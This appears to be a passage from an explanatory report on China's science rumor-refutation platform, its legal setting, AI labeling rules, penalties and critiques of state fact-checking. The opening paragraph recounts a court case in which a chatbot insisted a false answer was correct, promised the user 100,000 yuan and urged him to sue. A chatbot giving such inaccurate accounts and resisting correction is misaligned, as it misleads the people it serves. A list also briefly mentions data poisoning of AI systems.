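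Chatbots don't always correct an error when a user points it out. *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, describes the case of a man surnamed Liang, who asked an AI app about a vocational college in Yunnan in June 2025 and found that some of its answer was false. When he objected, the app insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was not, and suggested that he sue. He sued and lost. The court held that an AI can't make a binding promise, and that the company had warned users adequately and taken reasonable steps to make its answers reliable.

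### Using AI to refute rumors

Under the science platform's original plan, internet companies were supposed to use AI to find suspicious claims. In early 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed going much further, with a national monitoring system that would combine the CAC's tracking of online opinion with CAST's Science Popularization China database. Software would detect recurring rumors early, block them and show the matching corrections to more people. They also recommended AI checking tools for ordinary users and smaller internet companies, and wanted chatbots to draw on their proposed collection of agreed facts. They regarded the science platform as a foundation for this kind of cooperation.

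Under the proposal to connect chatbots to official corrections, a chatbot could give the platform's answer as soon as someone asks about hangnails, with no separate search. Everyone would also get the same answer, including any mistakes. If every chatbot in China had repeated the early "false" verdict on the claim about a new SARS virus, a person with doubts would have had nowhere else to ask. Automatic blocking would make such an error worse, because the original claim would disappear too. The proposal therefore seems much safer for old food rumors than for new diseases, and any shared collection of corrections would need a quick way to withdraw a wrong answer.

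AI can also help produce corrections. Wang Fan told China National Radio that an ordinary health worker at a community clinic has neither the time nor the skill to film and edit videos, and that AI offers a ready template. It could also help experts who are new to writing for the public. But Liu Aiqi thinks that mass-producing science content with AI is dangerous, and in his own writing he uses it only to look up facts he can check. The two views are compatible if a qualified person reads every script before publication, but this takes experts' time, and a clinic that makes many videos may be tempted to skip the review.

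## Its place in China's laws and agencies for online information

Chinese regulators singled out rumors in November 2026, including one that long-term use of blood pressure drugs makes blood vessels brittle. A patient who believes this may stop taking the pills, which makes the rumor more dangerous than most claims on the science platform's lists. The platform can publish a cardiologist's answer, but only other bodies can remove the post, close the account or punish the writer.

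| Body | What it does about a false science claim |
|---|---|
| Science platform | Explains why the claim is wrong |
| Government departments, such as the health ministry | Correct harmful claims in their own fields and warn offenders |
| CAC | Sets rules for internet companies, runs campaigns, disciplines companies and accounts |
| Internet companies | Remove or label posts, restrict accounts, show users corrections |
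| Police | Detain or fine people who deliberately spread rumors, and investigate crimes |

The platform's verdicts appear to have no legal force. The Science Popularization Law calls associations such as CAST the main "social force" in this work, a term that distinguishes them from the government, and it makes government departments responsible for correcting false claims. It does not require a company to delete a post because CAST's experts have called it wrong. A verdict may still influence moderation in practice, since a moderator assessing the blood pressure claim has few better sources. Three of the platform's sponsors are also government departments, so the health ministry could adopt the cardiologist's opinion as its own. There is no public information on how often moderators or departments use the verdicts in these ways.

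### The Science Popularization Law

Before legislators revised this law on December 25, 2024, it had no specific provisions on false claims. According to Wu and colleagues, other laws mostly dealt with deliberate falsehoods after the event. The Cybersecurity Law required companies to stop information that laws and regulations prohibited, but it gave them no clear basis for acting against someone who made an honest mistake about blood pressure drugs.

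Article 35 now requires anyone who offers science popularization products, services or information to make sure that they are lawful and scientific, with no false or erroneous content.

Article 36 requires the departments to correct claims that spread widely and do serious social harm. It also requires internet companies that find users spreading false and erroneous information to act at once to stop it. Only the departments' duty depends on a claim's reach and harm, so the article, read literally, requires a company to act against any false science claim it finds, including the one about instant noodles, even when no department has to correct it.

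Each department corrects claims in its own field. Xu explains that the science authorities cover new areas such as quantum computing and gene editing, while the health and agriculture authorities cover disease and farming. Some claims involve several fields. When people take odd animal behavior as a sign of a coming earthquake, Xu wants the earthquake, environment, weather and agriculture agencies to examine the claim together, though a joint review seems slow for a rumor that an earthquake is imminent.

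Under Article 54, the responsible department can order offenders to make corrections, issue a warning or public criticism, and confiscate illegal gains. Managers and staff who were directly responsible can face disciplinary action. The article does not provide for fines or detention, but under Article 59 offenders can also face civil claims, police penalties and prosecution if their conduct meets the tests for those.

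Neither Article 35 nor Article 54 mentions intent, and "erroneous" covers good-faith mistakes. A doctor who repeats outdated advice therefore breaks the same rule as a pill seller who invents a study. Wu and colleagues defend this breadth because honest mistakes also mislead people, and because the older laws gave authorities vague standards and made cases hard to prove. The mild penalties make the breadth easier to accept, since a doctor who earned nothing from the mistake has no earnings to confiscate and would probably just have to correct it.

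Deciding what counts as erroneous is harder. The law doesn't define the term or provide a way to settle disagreements among scientists. Wu and colleagues want detailed rules on how to judge claims, enforce the law and scale the penalties.

### Rules for AI-generated content

The CAC's deep synthesis rules of November 2022 cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. According to Sixth Tone, they require services that host such content to label it, remove anything harmful and set up "rumor-refutation mechanisms". Companies could presumably meet part of this duty by linking to the science platform's articles, but the rules give the platform itself no powers.

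The CAC issued the labeling measures in March 2025 with the National Radio and Television Administration and two other ministries. They took effect that September. Users and companies must put a visible label on AI-generated text, audio, pictures and video, along with hidden data that makes the file traceable.

A label identifies a post's source but doesn't show whether the post is true. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested how labels affect belief. They took 16 of the science platform's articles on food safety and disease from its lists for January 2023 to March 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite the articles in the style of Weibo posts, some giving the correct science and others the rumor. After a trial with 50 people, they kept four accurate and four misleading posts.

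In the main experiment, between March and May 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of all eight posts on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly showed each post with or without a red label warning that AI had generated it.

The labels lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and made misleading posts more believable. Lin and Zhang had expected the opposite because they thought labels would make readers more careful. The drop for accurate posts was larger among people with more negative views of AI. Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which makes false claims that look factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes careful explanations less believable.

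A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their own judgment. Lin and Zhang had chosen accurate posts that the trial group found credible and misleading posts that it did not, so this uncertainty would move both sets of ratings toward the middle and produce much the same result.

The experiment also predates the official labels, and it left out the usernames, likes and comments that normally appear beside a post. Its results are good reason to doubt that labels alone protect people from false health claims, but weaker evidence that the current labels do harm. Lin and Zhang propose a second label warning that nobody has independently verified the content, but they have not tested this label.

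### Penalties

When police punish someone for spreading rumors, they usually do so under the public security penalties law, which covers offenses too minor for a criminal trial. The current Article 29, quoted in the police notice of November 2026, applies to people who deliberately spread rumors, falsely report dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents, or deliberately disturb public order by other means. The usual penalty is 5 to 10 days' detention, and police can add a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). In minor cases, they can impose up to 5 days' detention or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. Older reports, including Sixth Tone's from 2025, give the previous maximum fine of 500 yuan.

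Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law is much harsher but narrower. It covers invented reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police incidents. Someone who invents and spreads such a report, or spreads one knowing it is false, can get up to three years in prison if it seriously disturbs social order, and three to seven years if the consequences are serious. Two people whose company used AI to make a video of a factory-zone fire each received 13 months in prison, according to Sixth Tone.

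A lie about blood pressure drugs would not fit easily into any of those four kinds of report, but it could fall under Article 29, which covers rumors in general. Article 29 is also less clear about honest mistakes, because a person can deliberately forward a false message they believe.

Of the ten AI cases in the November notice, police treated three as criminal and seven as administrative, including the invented norovirus outbreak and the "toxic rice" video. Xinhua's Li Minghui (2026) reported an earlier list in June, in *公安部网安局公布10起网络谣言违法犯罪典型案例*. It included an invented car crash outside a Shandong high school and false news of extra driving-test items, which six people in the driving-school trade had spread to attract customers. Scientific expertise could not have settled either case, and police described the harm in terms of public order.

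### The CAC's measures in 2026

On May 14, 2026, the CAC published a guide to refuting rumors. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published guide to online rumour debunking* (2026), the guide encourages users to check official sources, watch for exaggerated or misleading language and examine the supporting evidence.

The CAC also started a campaign that spring against misuse of AI. Piyao's review of May 2026 lists its targets as data poisoning (feeding bad data to AI systems), missing labels, mass-produced "digital slop", false information, violent or vulgar content, and impersonation. Some content was evidently still unlabeled eight months after the labeling measures took effect.

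The campaign closest to the science platform's work came in November. Xinhua reported on November 6 that the CAC had ordered a two-month nationwide campaign against rumors about science and health, with four targets:

- invented health rumors, such as the one about blood pressure drugs, or the claim that heated MSG is toxic
- false claims to expertise, including staged videos in clinics and titles such as "national first-class nutritionist"
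- AI-generated health rumors, including face-swaps of well-known experts, forged official notices and false death rates that people induce chatbots to produce
- invented recovery stories that draw patients and older people into private chats, where someone sells them a product

Under the first target, the CAC criticizes accounts that make sweeping claims under labels such as "science refuting rumors" (科学辟谣), which is also the science platform's name. The CAC did not mention the platform, but the phrase is common, so viewers can't assume that CAST was involved in a video that uses it.

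Companies have to keep these rumors out of their rankings and recommendations, build databases of keywords and typical cases, and label posts as refuted. They also have to add more authoritative content and send people corrections through pop-ups and private messages. This could help the science platform more than any new power would, because people would no longer have to look for its answers. It is not yet clear whether companies will use its articles for this.

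Accounts that give medical advice must display verified credentials, not just a vague profile description such as "doctor at a certain hospital". China Daily's *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization* describes an earlier notice, from August 2025, that prohibited advertisements for medical services, drugs, medical devices and health foods, and required hospitals to supervise what their staff do online.

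Private chats will probably be the hardest part of the campaign. *合力筑牢科普健康类信息防线* (Yang, 2026), a commentary for the state-run Legal Daily, attributes the spread of health rumors partly to lax review by some companies and notes that private channels are hidden and hard to trace. A keyword database is little use against a saleswoman who talks to pensioners in a closed group. The campaign was still running in early December, so it is too early to judge its results.

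### When the state decides what is a rumor

Under these rules, some part of the government usually makes the final decision about what is false. Critics argue that correction can then become censorship, and they most often cite the case of Li Wenliang.

Kecheng Fang recounts the case of Li Wenliang in a chapter of Wasserman and Madrid-Morales's *Disinformation in the Global South* (2022). On January 1, 2020, police in Wuhan announced that they had punished eight people, including Li, for spreading false information about pneumonia. Xinhua repeated the announcement and added that health authorities had found no significant spread from person to person. Li had based his warning on a patient's medical report. He later said in an interview about the reprimand that a healthy society should have more than one voice. He died of Covid-19 on February 7.

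Li's only mistake was misnaming the disease, which is the kind of error that "erroneous" now covers. The 2024 law might not have applied to his message, since writing to former classmates may not count as science popularization. But the law has no exception for warnings given in good faith.

The science platform had no known part in Li's punishment. Fang argues more broadly that the Chinese state has copied the look of fact-checking, such as colored ratings beside each claim, without its independence or methods. Fang and an assistant analyzed 751 Covid-19 articles published between January and June 2020 by Piyao and Jiao Zhen, a fact-checking service of the internet company Tencent.

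| Fang's measure | Piyao | Jiao Zhen |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies, share of cited sources | 63.0% | 20.4% |
| Experts, share of cited sources | 11.2% | 46.2% |
| Articles that cite only one source | 90.3% | 87.8% |

Both services rated every claim that questioned the government's response as false. Piyao also called the claim that the pandemic had harmed China's foreign relations a "false rumor," citing only a government white paper and a vice foreign minister's remarks about it.

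Many of Piyao's articles denied outbreaks in particular towns. Relying on a single government source for such a denial can be reasonable, since the local government often knows whether there is an outbreak. But without a second source, readers could not tell an accurate denial from a cover-up, and events in Wuhan had just given them reason to suspect one. Authorities issued punishments as well as corrections, and the Ministry of Public Security said police had handled 5,511 cases of false and harmful information by February 21, 2020.

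Fang did not study the science platform, and Global Voices was writing about Piyao and the wider system. Much of their criticism doesn't apply to a service that mostly answers questions about food and health. The party has little reason to care about questions such as how long noodles take to digest, and a correct answer is still correct when a state website publishes it. Jiao Zhen's record supports this distinction between health questions and politics. In the first month of Fang's sample, 74.3 percent of its articles dealt with the virus and how to avoid it, and Fang thinks it did some independent work on those subjects. From March onward, 71.2 percent dealt with the government's handling of the epidemic, all of them favorably.

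The complaint about methods applies better here, because a short article about pumpkins that gives one expert's verdict and no links has the same weakness as one about foreign policy.

Health claims can also become political. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that in February 2026 the CAC and the National Healthcare Security Administration announced measures against accounts over false information about centralized procurement, in which the state buys drugs in bulk to lower their price. A patient who writes that a cheap blood pressure pill from this program doesn't work is both making a medical claim and criticizing a policy. The November campaign raises a similar worry, because it targets people who use phrases like "revealing the truth they covered up" to reject authoritative institutions. Most people who use such phrases online are probably selling something, but someone in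 Wuhan in January 2020 could have used that one and been right.

Other Chinese fact-checkers avoid the problem by generally not checking official news outlets or claims about domestic affairs, Peng reports in *The Rise of Fact-Checking in China* (2024). The founder of You Ju, a service that checks international news, admits to regular self-censorship. He Zhen Lu, a student project at Nanjing University, did check an environment minister's claim that China's air was improving faster than that of developed countries. It rated the claim half true because World Bank data showed rapid improvement, but the claim left out how polluted the air still was. CAST's experts could easily judge a claim like that, but there seems to be no public example of the science platform rating a minister's claim.

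Wu and colleagues defend official correction by arguing that the government's public power helps it win the trust and support of other groups, so that scientific societies, media and companies work together and give the same answer. They cite the science platform as a working example. Peng cites a related argument by Yu Xin and colleagues, who see Chinese fact-checking as a set of tools for countering divisive rumors and building shared knowledge. This is convincing for blood pressure drugs, since a patient who hears the same thing from a doctor, a website and a phone notification is less likely to stop taking them. It is much less convincing when the shared answer is wrong, as it was about person-to-person spread in Wuhan.

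It is also unclear how well the agencies cooperate. Wu and colleagues write that, before the 2024 revision, separate agencies handled monitoring, correction and punishment, and many refutation services worked on their own. Their source for the last point is an article from August 2019, the month the science platform opened, so it describes the problem the platform was meant to solve and can't show whether the platform succeeded. Coordination was still a concern in June 2026, when the notice that Sina carried gave it as a reason for renaming Piyao's channels. The notice also called Piyao, the regulator's service, the country's main platform for refuting online rumors, which makes CAST's platform secondary.

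A weak scientific claim from the state's own media would best test the science platform's independence. State media made such a claim on January 31, 2020, when they reported that Shuanghuanglian, a herbal liquid that people take for colds, could inhibit the new coronavirus. Shoppers rushed to buy it. The finding came from laboratory work, which can't show that a medicine prevents or cures a disease in people. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the episode, but only to support the point that the pursuit of clicks makes online writing simple and extreme. They don't discuss state media's role.

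No record of what the science platform published that week seems to be available. A prompt correction would be good evidence that the platform was independent, while silence would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because it was only five months old and had many other rumors to answer.

The nearest comparison is Jiao Zhen, which checked at least eight claims that traditional Chinese medicine worked against Covid-19 and rated most of them "no conclusion". Fang suspects it feared angering the authorities, since President Xi Jinping is a keen supporter of traditional medicine. "No conclusion" can be a fair rating for an untested drug, and might have been right for Shuanghuanglian. The rating is harder to defend for another of the eight claims, that an antibacterial genital lotion prevents diseases such as SARS, because Jiao Zhen's own pharmacist had found no solid study to support it.
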